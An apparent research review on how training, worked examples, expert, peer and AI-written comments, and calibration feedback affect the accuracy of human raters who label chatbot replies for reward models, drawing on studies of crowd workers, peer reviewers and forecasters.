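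The newer estimate, 0.50, is the safer of the two, but it may still be too high. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) argues that past studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy for the training to look effective. Still, 0.50 is slightly more than the average of 0.41 that Kluger and DeNisi found for feedback in general, and far more than the 0.03 they found on very complex tasks. Scoring a manager on five dimensions is fairly complex, so the comparison somewhat supports the idea that feedback on difficult work needs to include an explanation.

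An older method, rater error training, did much worse. It warns people about common errors, such as scoring everyone too generously, crowding scores around the middle of the scale, or letting one good quality raise all the other scores (the halo effect). The trainer tells raters which of these errors they made in a practice round and urges them to spread their scores out. Sinclair (2000) recounts in *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* that the first results looked good, and raters were still making fewer of these errors six months after a workshop. But a later review found that the training didn't make ratings more accurate, and in two cases made them less accurate.

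Warning raters about a pattern in their scores doesn't help them recognise a dangerous reply. If a company tells a rater that they are too generous, they might take a point off every score, which lowers their average, but still prefer the bleach reply to the one that suggested vinegar alone. A rater warned about favouring long answers may start marking down good long answers along with the padded ones.

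### Accurate about what?

A rater can agree with the experts in one respect and differ from them in another. Suppose experts and a rater score two replies from 1 to 5.

| Reply | Safety: experts | Safety: rater | Clarity: experts | Clarity: rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar alone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Bleach and vinegar | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished four kinds of accuracy in such ratings:

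- Elevation is the overall level. The experts' four scores average 3.5 and the rater's average 4, so the rater is half a point too generous.
- Differential elevation concerns the order of the replies. The experts put the vinegar reply a point ahead on average (4 against 3), while the rater puts it a point behind (3.5 against 4.5).
- Stereotype accuracy concerns the criteria, averaged over replies. The experts think these replies are two points better on clarity than on safety. The rater sees no difference.
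- Differential accuracy is knowing which reply is strong on which criterion. The rater does notice that the bleach reply is better on clarity than on safety, but puts the gap at one point instead of four.

A reward model learns from which whole reply the rater prefers, so differential elevation matters most for RLHF. But it may be one of the kinds of accuracy that frame-of-reference training improves least. Sinclair describes a 1993 experiment by Stamoulis and Hauenstein in which the training improved stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy but not elevation or differential elevation. Stamoulis and Hauenstein's explanation was that trainers discuss one person at a time on every dimension, so trainees learn to compare dimensions but get little practice comparing people. Roch and colleagues also found that the training did not improve all measures of accuracy equally.

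One remedy is to discuss one dimension at a time and compare everyone on it. When Hauenstein and two colleagues tested this in 1999, they found no clear difference from the usual method, perhaps because their good, average and poor performers were too easy to tell apart. In a master's thesis, Sinclair used five levels of performance instead of three, and the new method gave the best results for differential elevation. A single thesis is limited evidence, but the change is easy to make. A trainer could put several practice replies side by side and ask raters which is safest, then which is clearest.

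### Lecture, practice or feedback

Frame-of-reference training combines a lecture on standards, practice ratings and feedback on those ratings. An employer would want to know whether all three are necessary.

McCusker and Hauenstein designed their experiment to separate the effects of a lecture, practice ratings, and feedback on those ratings. Repeated practice made people more accurate, and feedback increased the gain. The lecture made raters agree more with each other, but no more accurate than the control group. A company that checked only how often its raters agreed would wrongly conclude that the lecture had made them more accurate.

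Sinclair told members of a control group how far their ratings were from the experts' but gave them no instruction in how to rate better. Sinclair found some evidence that this feedback alone improved some types of accuracy. That may be because raters learn more from a numerical difference than from being told they are wrong. A rater who gave 4 for safety and learns that the experts gave 1 knows both the direction and the size of the error, and can go back to the reply to look for a serious problem.

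An earlier experiment points the other way. Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback*, assigned 99 students to frame-of-reference training, a version in which an expert also thought aloud while rating, or basic instructions only. Within each group, students did zero, one or three practice ratings. The next day they all rated seven videotaped interviews on a five-point scale. On average, students with only basic instructions scored the interviewers 0.43 points higher than the experts did, compared with 0.18 after frame-of-reference training and 0.20 after the think-aloud version. The amount of practice made no significant difference to accuracy.

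Practice may still help, for several reasons. The students who practised with only basic instructions got no feedback on their ratings. The trained students all watched a demonstration video and heard the experts' scores and reasons for it, so even those who did no practice ratings had studied a worked example. With 33 students at each level of practice, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.7 or more. The training also took three and a half hours and the basic instructions only half an hour, so the control group was weak in the way McCusker and Hauenstein criticised. McCusker and Hauenstein's result is better evidence on the lecture. Cesare and Dickinson's result suggests that one well-explained example may provide much of the benefit of several practice rounds.

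Professionals may gain less than students. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and found no significant effect. A trial this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. But surgeons have presumably seen many knots and may already share a standard, whereas most of the students in Gorman's studies had never rated anyone.

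### Worked examples on hard web searches

Rating a chatbot's answer often means checking facts, and Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested ways to train crowd workers for a similar task in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*. They gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk questions that usually took several searches to answer, and assigned 1,872 workers in rotation to five conditions. One group went straight to the five test questions, while the other four first did two training tasks. One of these four groups answered two extra questions without feedback, and another answered two questions and then saw the correct answer and an expert's solution to each. The third read two expert solutions, and the fourth checked two solutions by other workers.

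| Training | Accuracy | Finished all tasks | Training cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 38% | $0.00 |
| Extra practice | 55% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Gold items, then expert solution | 52% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Expert examples | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Checking others' solutions | 56% | 29% | $1.00 |

Workers who read the expert examples were the most accurate and the least likely to give up. Their gain of 11 points over no training is an effect size of about 0.4, and it was the only statistically significant gain of the four in this column.

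The accuracy column covers only workers who finished all five test questions, so it probably overstates accuracy in the conditions with high dropout. If the less able or less patient workers leave, those who remain will score higher on average even if they learned nothing. This mostly doesn't affect the comparison between expert examples and no training, because nearly the same share of workers finished in both. When the columns are combined, finishers gave about 94 correct answers for every 100 workers who started in the no-training condition, compared with 118 for expert examples and 50 for gold items.

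The gold-item result is surprising, because those workers got practice and the same expert solutions that worked so well on their own. Doroudi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the wrong answers. A common mistake was to stop at an intermediate step, such as giving the title of a story when the question asked for something further. On all four questions where this mistake was common, it made up a smaller share of the gold-item group's errors than of any other group's. On the one question without an obvious intermediate answer, 26% of the gold-item group answered correctly, compared with 43% of workers with no training.

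The gold items seem to have taught people to avoid one specific error without teaching them how to search. Workers who have just finished a question may look at the expert's solution only long enough to see whether they were right. Those who were right may also decide they are already good enough and put in less effort. This fits feedback intervention theory, in which people act only on the gaps they notice. The payment rules probably contributed, because workers in the example condition got 10 cents for reading each solution and couldn't move on for 30 seconds, while workers in the gold-item condition could skip the solution without losing anything.

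This may also explain why the experiment's results differed from those of McCusker and Hauenstein, who found that practice with feedback worked. Trainees in a classroom have to listen to the trainer explain each gap, but a crowd worker can close the window. Doroudi and colleagues suggest asking workers how the expert's approach differed from their own, though they did not test this.

The examples may have helped partly by leading workers to put in more effort. The expert solutions were long, and workers who read them spent 9.6 minutes on each test question, versus 8.3 for untrained workers and 6.7 for the gold-item group. They also said the examples taught them more about what the task required than about searching in general. That isn't much of a drawback for people who rate AI replies, since knowing how thoroughly to check a reply is a large part of their job.

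Experts need time to write good examples, so the researchers ran a second experiment to see whether other workers' solutions could replace expert examples. In the first experiment, workers tended to be more accurate after checking longer solutions (a correlation of 0.46), and whether those solutions were correct made no clear difference. In the second, the researchers therefore gave some workers a short solution to check, then one of at least 800 characters. These workers did about as well as those who read expert examples. In AI rating, another rater's detailed explanation might similarly be useful for training even if its final label is wrong, but a company would want to test that before showing new raters a confident argument that the bleach reply is safe.

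### Feedback from experts and from peers

Gold items did poorly in Doroudi and colleagues' 2016 experiment, but *Learning from the Crowd* (Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues, 2016) shows that item-by-item feedback can work well when it explains each error. In that experiment, 240 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals and ticked boxes to show whether each ingredient contained protein, fat, carbohydrate or fibre. Everyone did five meals without feedback, ten with whatever feedback their group received, and five more without it. Before the feedback, workers got 76% of the boxes right.

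After each meal, one group saw a dietitian's answer beside their own, with a comment explaining it. They were 7.5 percentage points more accurate on the last five meals than on the first five. For ingredients the researchers deliberately repeated, such as beans and avocado, the gain was 11.1 points. The control group, which practiced without feedback, did not improve. The larger gain on repeated ingredients suggests that workers partly learned facts about particular foods. Similarly, feedback about mixing bleach and vinegar might help a rater catch bleach and ammonia more often, but we shouldn't expect it to help them spot bad legal advice.

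Feedback from other workers was less useful. Groups that saw their peers' verdicts on whether an answer was right, with explanations of the errors, did not improve. The pooled verdicts were right 81% of the time overall but only 63% for nuts, so many workers received confident corrections that were wrong.

A group that saw how many peers had chosen each answer gained 3.0 points. This is weaker evidence than the result for expert feedback, because the group's gain on repeated ingredients was not statistically significant. Mamykina and colleagues think the display helped because most mistakes were omissions. A worker who had ticked only protein for beans could see that others had ticked fibre and reconsider. The display would help much less with an error most people share. Only 4% of workers got nuts completely right, and a rater who passed the bleach reply might be reassured to see that nearly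 everyone else had passed it too.

### Training or help during the task

A company could also skip the training and give raters better tools. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project had its annotators use search engines and language models. To compare versions of its labeling process, the project had the same annotators label three similar sets of preference data, each under different conditions, and trained a reward model on each set.

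The starting model averaged 71.0 on a range of benchmarks. Labels made from only the conversation and the two replies raised the score to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when annotators also saw a description of each task and guidelines written for that item, and 74.2 with the full protocol, which added detailed rules and outside tools. Before the test, the three sets had produced models whose scores differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be explained that way.

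*Skywork-Reward-V2* measured the models and not the annotators, so we can't compare its 3.2 points with an effect size from rater training. The protocol also changed the rules and the tools together, which makes their effects hard to separate. But it's reasonable to think that looking something up helps more than any amount of training when the rater lacks a fact. No course could cover every chemical, drug and tax rule that users ask about, and a rater who can search while rating doesn't need to remember them.

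A rater has to notice that something needs checking before a search engine can help. The bleach reply was polite and well organised, so the rater saw no reason to look anything up. A search also doesn't settle how to weigh a small risk against a helpful answer. Worked examples can teach raters to make both judgments, so the best use of training may be to show them when and how to use their tools.

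### Recent practice with AI annotators

Recent AI projects use parts of frame-of-reference training, usually without testing whether those parts work. For *Help Me Write a Story*, annotators read detailed instructions and examples, then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already annotated. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) describes a procedure closer to the full method. A new annotator studied the guidelines, labeled 60 items from earlier pilot rounds, and discussed every disagreement with one of the original annotators before starting on the real set.

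In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowd workers marked errors in texts. The researchers gave 230 workers a tutorial and a five-item test, then invited 50 of them to the main task. The tutorial may have taught the workers something, but we can't tell much about its effect from the final group's accuracy because so few workers were selected.

None of these three projects compared trained annotators with untrained ones. Researchers do run controlled experiments on annotation, but on other questions. For example, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared crowd workers who labeled quotations with and without suggestions from a language model, which tests help during the task. Other researchers have trained people to state preferences the way a learning algorithm assumes they do, rather than to be more accurate.

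### A training round for chatbot raters

The experiments suggest a first training round of about 90 minutes. It would start with the criteria and their order of priority, but only briefly, because the lecture did the least to improve accuracy.

Raters would then study five or six worked examples, including at least one reply at each level of the scale. Each example would give the expert's scores and the steps that led to them. For the bleach reply, the expert might write that it read well but told the user to mix two cleaning products, that a search showed the mixture gives off chlorine gas, and that this outweighed everything else. Raters would have to mark the sentence that decided the score before moving on, so they couldn't just skim.

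Next they would rate about ten new replies using the tools they will have at work. After committing to each score, they would immediately see the expert's score and the reason for it, then write a line on what the expert did differently. The set should include harmless replies that look alarming, or raters may learn to flag anything that mentions chemicals. In *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*, 36 people who score language tests and graduate admissions tests said that feedback on accuracy needs to be immediate, concise and specific about the reason. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, notes that such raters rarely get immediate feedback in practice because it takes so much effort to produce. A fixed practice set takes much less effort than commenting on each rater's finished work, because an expert writes each explanation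 once and every new rater can use it.

The round could end with a group discussion in which raters rank several practice replies on each criterion in turn and then overall. They should quote the passages that support their judgments. Sinclair describes research by Sulsky and Day in which people with frame-of-reference training were more likely to "remember" behaviour that fitted their impression of someone but had never happened. People rating AI replies have an advantage because they can reread the reply.

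To test the training, the employer would randomly assign some new raters to it and the rest to an equally long session of general material. Detecting a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations would take about 64 people in each group. Both groups would then rate the same unfamiliar replies, and the employer would compare hit rates, false-alarm rates and the number who quit. It should repeat the test a month later, because Gorman, Cesare and Dickinson, Doroudi and Mamykina all tested people within about a day of training them.

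## Do comments on finished work make raters and reviewers better?

An employer can keep teaching raters after their training ends by commenting on the work they hand in. This costs more than a fixed practice set, but it can improve labels in two ways. The rater may correct the label that received the comment, and may also learn something that improves later labels, including those nobody comments on. Most of the research measures the first benefit, but the second matters more to an employer whose raters each produce thousands of labels.

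### Crowd workers who assessed themselves

Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, tried to give crowd workers comments while they were still working. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote reviews of six products they owned, for $1.50 in total. They all first read instructions that listed the main features of a good review and showed good and bad examples.

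One group then wrote its six reviews without feedback. A second group assessed each of its own reviews right after writing it, using a form with ten statements (such as "I compared this product to others") and an overall rating from 1 to 9. For the third group, a member of the research team filled in the same form and added comments while the worker wrote the next review. Workers in the second and third groups could revise their reviews.

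| | No feedback | Self-assessment | Expert comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers analysed | 49 | 20 | 36 |
| Expert rating of first drafts (1–9) | 5.69 | 6.35 | 6.01 |
| Change in rating with each review | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Share of reviews revised | – | 24.8% | 56.5% |

For the two feedback groups, the ratings cover only first drafts of reviews written after the first assessment, so they measure whether workers wrote a better review of the next product. Relative to the variation between individual reviews, the effect size was about 0.5 for self-assessment and about 0.25 for expert comments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers who assessed their own reviews improved steadily, while the trend for those who received expert comments was too weak to distinguish clearly from no trend.

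The expert comments did get people to revise more. A copy editor rated the revised reviews 5.87 on average and the originals 5.58, but revisions made after expert comments improved the reviews no more than revisions made after self-assessment.

People learned at least as much from filling in a form themselves as from an expert's assessment, perhaps because the form contained the expert's knowledge of what makes a good review and they had to apply it to something they had just written. The no-feedback group had read much the same advice in the instructions but could ignore it. Self-assessors also saw the form straight after each review, while the expert's assessment of the first review arrived only after the worker had written the second. In Doroudi's experiment, crowd workers could skip the expert's solution and learned little from it, which also suggests that people have to do something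 with advice to learn from it.

Dropout is the main reason to distrust these results. In the self-assessment group, 78% of workers quit before the sixth review, compared with 61% in the expert-comment group and 47% in the no-feedback group. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments may have driven away weak workers as well as taught the rest. They also excluded workers who quit before the feedback could have affected them, which removed 25 people from the two feedback groups and nobody from the no-feedback group. If people who quit early write worse reviews, this exclusion alone would make feedback look useful. The steady improvement among self-assessors is harder to explain this way, because it is measured against each worker's own earlier reviews, but it comes from 20 people.

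Writing a product review also differs from rating a chatbot's reply. A reviewer can easily tell whether they compared the product with others, but a rater who doesn't know that mixing bleach and vinegar gives off chlorine gas would tick "I made sure that the advice is safe" for a reply that recommends it. Dow's self-assessors rated their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the expert's (0.20). Self-assessment might therefore make people more thorough, but an employer shouldn't use the scores to decide whose work to trust.

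### AI comments on 19,000 peer reviews

Peer reviewers are more like raters, since they read long, difficult material, score it on several criteria and give reasons. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written comments on peer reviews in a very large trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments.

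An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system read the review and the paper, but not the reviewer's scores. It looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024) each drafted comments. A third copy merged the two lists, a fourth removed comments that were wrong, unclear or nitpicking, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

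In one case, a reviewer had asked only how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system's comment was that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, which might already answer the question. The reviewer then revised the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Before the reviewer saw any comments, language models also tested whether the comments were constructive, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review, and were correctly formatted. If the comments failed, the system started again, and if they failed a second time, it posted nothing. More than 96% passed.

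None of these four tests checks whether a comment is true. For that, the system relied on the fourth copy of the model and on a rule that it could tell reviewers they had misread the paper only if it was certain and could quote the passage. It therefore rarely did so, and most of its comments asked reviewers to be more specific. This is a sensible way to avoid annoying thousands of volunteers with false corrections, but the rater who passed the bleach reply needed to be told they were wrong. A request for detail, such as "How did you check that this is safe?", might still have helped a little if it had prompted them to search.

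The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for comments and kept 22,364 as controls. Of those selected, 18,946 received comments, typically three or four. The system classified another 2,692 as good enough already, and its comments on the remaining 829 failed the tests.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of the controls. This 17-point gap slightly overstates the effect, because only the control figure includes reviews that needed no comments. If reviewers revised those at the same rate as the controls, they would have revised about 24% of all the reviews selected for comments, and the gap would be 14 to 15 points. That is still a large effect, given that reviewers were free to ignore the comments.

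The researchers used a language model to count the suggestions that reviewers took up, and the total was 12,222. That is about two thirds of the suggestions made to reviewers who revised, but fewer than one in five of the 69,836 that the system made in all. Reviewers who received fewer suggestions were more likely to act on them, though reviewers whose work attracts many suggestions may also be less willing to revise.

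Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The organisers' summary, Zou and Thakkar's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, presents this too broadly as AI feedback improving quality in 89% of cases. The 100 reviews all came from people who had revised their reviews and adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. Even if 89% of all the revised reviews were better, that would be about 24% of the reviews that received comments.

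The comments also lengthened the discussion that followed between authors and reviewers. Authors wrote 6% more in response to reviews selected for comments (855 words against 807), and reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. The reviews may have given authors more to respond to, or longer reviews may simply lead to longer replies. The papers' acceptance rates did not differ significantly (32.3% with comments and 30.8% without), and neither did the average change in reviewers' scores.

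We therefore have good evidence that AI comments can get busy experts to explain their judgments better, but no evidence that they make those judgments more accurate. In AI oversight, better explanations might be valuable where developers read raters' reasons, as they do with red-teamers' reports. They would help RLHF much less if the reward model learns only from which reply the rater preferred.

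### Does the next review get better?

The ICLR trial was not designed to test whether anyone became a better reviewer. The system commented once, on the first version of a review, and the researchers studied the effect on that review and the discussion of it. They also randomised by paper, so someone with several papers to review could have received comments on one and not on another. Anything they learned from the comments would have improved their control reviews too, making the comments look less effective. A test of transfer would randomly assign reviewers to receive comments or not, then compare reviews on which nobody had commented.

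*Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) reports two trials of feedback to reviewers at a medical journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Editors routinely rated every review from 1 to 5. The first trial randomly assigned reviewers with a median rating of 3 or lower to receive brief feedback from editors or not. The control group's ratings rose by 0.16 points, and the feedback group's fell by 0.13. Given the combined uncertainty in the two figures, the true effect of feedback was probably between a loss of 0.84 points and a gain of 0.26.

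The second trial also included average reviewers, and its feedback was longer and more supportive. Ratings rose by 0.06 points among reviewers who received feedback, compared with 0.12 among those who didn't. Callaham and colleagues concluded that simple written feedback doesn't seem to work.

There are a few reasons not to give up on comments because of this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) describes the feedback as a copy of the editor's rating of the review, which is closer to a score than to corrective guidance. The control group also received the other reviewers' reports and the editor's decision letter, and a reviewer can learn a good deal from reading a better report on the same paper. In the second trial, about a quarter of the reviewers produced too little data to analyse.

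The reviewers also had little chance to practise. In the second trial, 95 people supplied 324 reviews over 21 months, or about one each every six months. By the time the next paper arrived, many had probably forgotten what the editor said about the last one. A rater, by contrast, might see another reply about household chemicals the same afternoon.

More personal help for reviewers hasn't worked much better. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, paired new reviewers at the same journal with senior ones to discuss each of the newcomers' first three reviews. Bruce and colleagues looked at this trial alongside the two feedback trials and two trials of training, and found no overall improvement in review quality, though the results varied a lot.

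In another trial, reported in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 42 paid reviewers at a Norwegian foundation to receive one of two kinds of report. One gave general information about the last round of applications. The other showed reviewers how their own scores compared with the committee's, once before they started and again when they had done about 70% of their reviews and could still change them.

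On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with individual reports and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general ones. The difference between the two groups was not significant. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that the individual reports didn't explain how to interpret a proposal or weigh the criteria. A reviewer who learns that they score half a point higher than everyone else still doesn't know which proposals they overrated. Even so, 17 of the 18 reviewers who answered the question wanted the reports again. Employers who judge feedback by asking raters whether it is useful could easily be misled.

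Some evidence suggests that reviewers can learn to catch more errors. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) gave reviewers at a medical journal a workshop or a self-teaching package, and had them review three manuscripts at intervals of four to six months. According to Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, trained reviewers in a trial of this size found an average of 3.25 of 9 errors, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Both groups missed most of the errors, and the gain came from training rather than from comments on the reviewers' work.

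The best evidence for comments is still the experiment by Mamykina and colleagues, in which a dietitian's explanations made crowd workers better at labeling meals, even after the feedback stopped. These workers got a specific correction within moments and then labeled more meals of the same kind, while the journal reviewers got a general verdict and then waited months for a paper on something else. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered, but the work of rating AI outputs can be organised to be much more like labeling meals than reviewing for a journal.

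### Direct contact or a go-between

Large developers often hire raters through a vendor, so comments reach the raters through an intermediary. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year. Seven worked for IBM and could message the researchers, meet them and get an immediate reply. The other 40 worked for an outside company. The researchers gave its representative a batch of comments at a weekly meeting, and the representative decided what to pass on.

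The annotators talked with a chatbot that bases its answers on passages it looks up in a collection of documents. They had to ask questions the chatbot was likely to answer badly, check the passages and correct the answers, so the work combines a red-teamer's job with a rater's. The number of turns (a question and its answer) in which the annotator edited the answer roughly measures how often they found a question the chatbot couldn't answer well.

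In a pilot, both groups made the conversations too easy. The researchers told them this, gave them new examples, and added hints and a final checklist to the software. The in-house group also had meetings and a short practice round with live feedback.

| Average per conversation | In-house, pilot | External, pilot | In-house, later | External, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
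| Edited turns | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |

The two groups started out similar, and much of the later gap between 7.0 and 3.0 edited turns comes from the length of the conversations. The share of turns that were edited rose from about 41% to 92% in the in-house group and from about 28% to 71% in the external group, so the gap in shares grew from 13 percentage points to 21. The external group heard from the researchers only through a go-between and still improved a great deal, although the vendor had rejected 309 of its 800 conversations before the researchers counted the rest.

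In-house annotators then reviewed conversations from both groups. They accepted 110 of the 127 in-house conversations (87%) and 173 of the 251 external ones (69%). If those 251 were typical of what the vendor approved, about 42% of the external group's original work would have passed both checks.

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the better work to closer contact, but acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. Several other differences could explain the result. IBM paid its own annotators by the hour, while the external ones earned a fee for each accepted conversation and so had no financial incentive to make one longer. The in-house group spent 60 to 75 minutes on each conversation, and the external group mostly spent 30 to 45. Five of the seven in-house annotators had at least five years' experience, whereas 16 of the 24 external ones who answered a survey had less than three.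 Nobody assigned people to the groups at random, and the in-house reviewers may have preferred conversations written in their own group's style. To isolate the effect of contact, a company could give a randomly chosen half of its external annotators a direct channel to the researchers and leave everyone's pay unchanged.

Direct contact had another advantage that doesn't depend on this comparison. The in-house annotators told the researchers what confused them, and many of the same problems turned up in the external group's work. The researchers used this feedback to improve the guidelines and training videos for the external group, but they never got feedback from that group on the training material. Reviewers who comment on raters' work without hearing back from them will blame the raters for mistakes caused by unclear instructions.

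### Who should comment, how soon and how specifically

The easiest way to get comments on finished work is to have raters review their own. Before each label becomes final, a company could have the rater complete a short checklist of what they did, not what they concluded. "I looked up every chemical mixture and dose in the reply" is better than "the reply is safe", because a rater can honestly believe the second without having checked anything. This is a guess based on Dow's product reviews, but the checklist would take only a few seconds per label and would be easy to test.

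Experts are best used for errors that raters can't find alone because they lack the knowledge. The main obstacle is the time this takes. Dow's expert spent about 60 hours on the reviews, or roughly four minutes each, while workers took about six minutes to write one. Experts also disagree with each other. Dow's expert and the copy editor had a kappa of only 0.41 when they rated the same reviews. An expert who comments on a label should point to the guideline or fact behind the comment, so that the rater doesn't just learn that expert's taste.

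AI comments are fast and cheap enough to cover every piece of work, but research on giving them to annotators has barely begun. In *It's Not Just Labeling*, Li, Powell and Hammond (2025) proposed a tool in which a language model comments on the outlines people draw around objects in images, but they tested it on computer-generated outlines, without any people. The closest experiment with real annotators is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, which tested a model's suggested labels with 410 crowd workers. Seeing the suggestions made workers more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. Models scored much higher when graded against those labels than against labels from unaided workers.

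AI comments that arrive after a rater has committed to a label should sway the rater less than suggestions shown beforehand, but a rater who expects to be corrected may learn to give answers the AI won't correct. If the labels are for evaluating a model, neither that model nor a close relative should write the comments. An AI commenter could also begin as the ICLR system did, by asking raters to justify their labels and correcting them only when it can quote the evidence.

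A comment should reach the rater while they remember the item and can still change the label, and before they see many more like it. No trial here compared fast comments with slow ones, so this advice is based on the contrast between the meal and journal-review studies. A weekly batch sent through a vendor is probably too late for individual labels, though it may be fine for changes to the guidelines.

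Each comment should point to the passage the rater misjudged and explain how to judge it correctly, which could take two sentences for the bleach reply. One or two such comments a day will probably help more than a comment on every label, since ICLR reviewers tended to ignore more of the suggestions when they received many.

An employer can test whether comments teach raters lasting skills or only serve as proofreading by commenting on the work of a random half of its raters for a month and then stopping. If those raters are more accurate than the rest only during that month, the comments are proofreading, and the employer should compare their cost with that of having a second person rate the same items.

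## Can feedback teach raters how sure to be?

Comments can't prevent every mistake, so an employer also needs to know which labels to doubt. The rater who passed the bleach reply was 95% sure it was harmless. If they had said 60%, the employer could have asked a second person to read the reply before the label went into the training data. This only works if raters tend to be right more often when they are more confident, and feedback might strengthen that tendency.

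### Calibration and the Brier score

A rater is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the labels they are 80% sure of should be correct. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the label was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 50%.

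Suppose a rater is 90% sure of each of ten labels and gets six right. Their Brier score is

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33.

If they had given the same ten labels with 60% confidence, it would have been

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24.

The rater who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the employer still can't tell which four labels are wrong. Another rater might be certain of two labels, both right, and say 50% for the other eight, of which four are right. This rater is also perfectly calibrated and scores 0.20. They are better at discrimination, which means separating right judgments from wrong ones.

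Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe how the Brier score combines these two abilities with a third quantity, variability:

Brier score = variability + calibration error − discrimination.

With six labels in ten correct, variability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three raters. The overconfident rater's calibration error adds (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, for a total of 0.33. The rater who was certain of two labels has no calibration error, and discrimination subtracts 0.04, for a total of 0.20. An employer who looks only at the total can't tell whether a rater lacks calibration or discrimination, and training in one does little to improve the other.

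### Correctness feedback and misplaced confidence

Telling raters whether each judgment was right can change how their confidence relates to their accuracy, even if the feedback doesn't mention confidence. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. A person wrote one passage and the language model GPT-4o wrote the other, both continuing the same source text. For each of 17 scored pairs, participants chose the passage they thought was human and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the right answer after every pair or to get their results only at the end.

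People who got feedback after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. Their odds of answering correctly rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group showed no significant change.

Average confidence was almost the same with feedback (4.2) as without it (4.3), but it related to accuracy differently. Without feedback, people made the most errors when they were most confident, and they did worse than chance at the top of the scale. Each extra point of confidence went with a 13% drop in the odds of being right. With feedback, each extra point went with a 9% rise, though that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The two trends differ by about three standard errors, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback removed the link between high confidence and error, but the evidence that it made high confidence a sign of accuracy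 is weaker.

The participants' assumptions about AI writing help explain their errors. They found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet tended to assume that the more readable passage was human. Those without feedback also seem to have expected AI to write in a formal, static style. Someone who relies on a misleading cue will be most confident when the cue is strongest, which is also when they are most likely to be wrong. Several participants were consistently wrong, all of them in the group without feedback. The bleach rater may have made the same kind of mistake by assuming that a polite, well-organised reply was safe.

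The task resembles comparing two chatbot replies, although judging who wrote a passage is simpler than judging which reply is better. The main weakness is that Milička and colleagues measured accuracy while people were still getting feedback and did not test them later. They also used only one model, and cues that give away GPT-4o might mislead people about its successors. Because a 7-point scale doesn't give probabilities, the experiment measured discrimination but not, strictly speaking, calibration.

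### What calibration training changes

Psychologists have also given people direct feedback on their confidence. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *Training for calibration*, participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and stated a probability for each answer. After every session, they received a graph of their confidence against their accuracy and discussed it with a researcher for five to ten minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced similar results.

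Feedback of this kind seems to do little for discrimination. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people forecast the results of football games, making 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but not their discrimination. A separate group got feedback on their discrimination and didn't improve on any measure. A forecaster who learns that they can't tell likely winners from likely losers still doesn't know what to look for.

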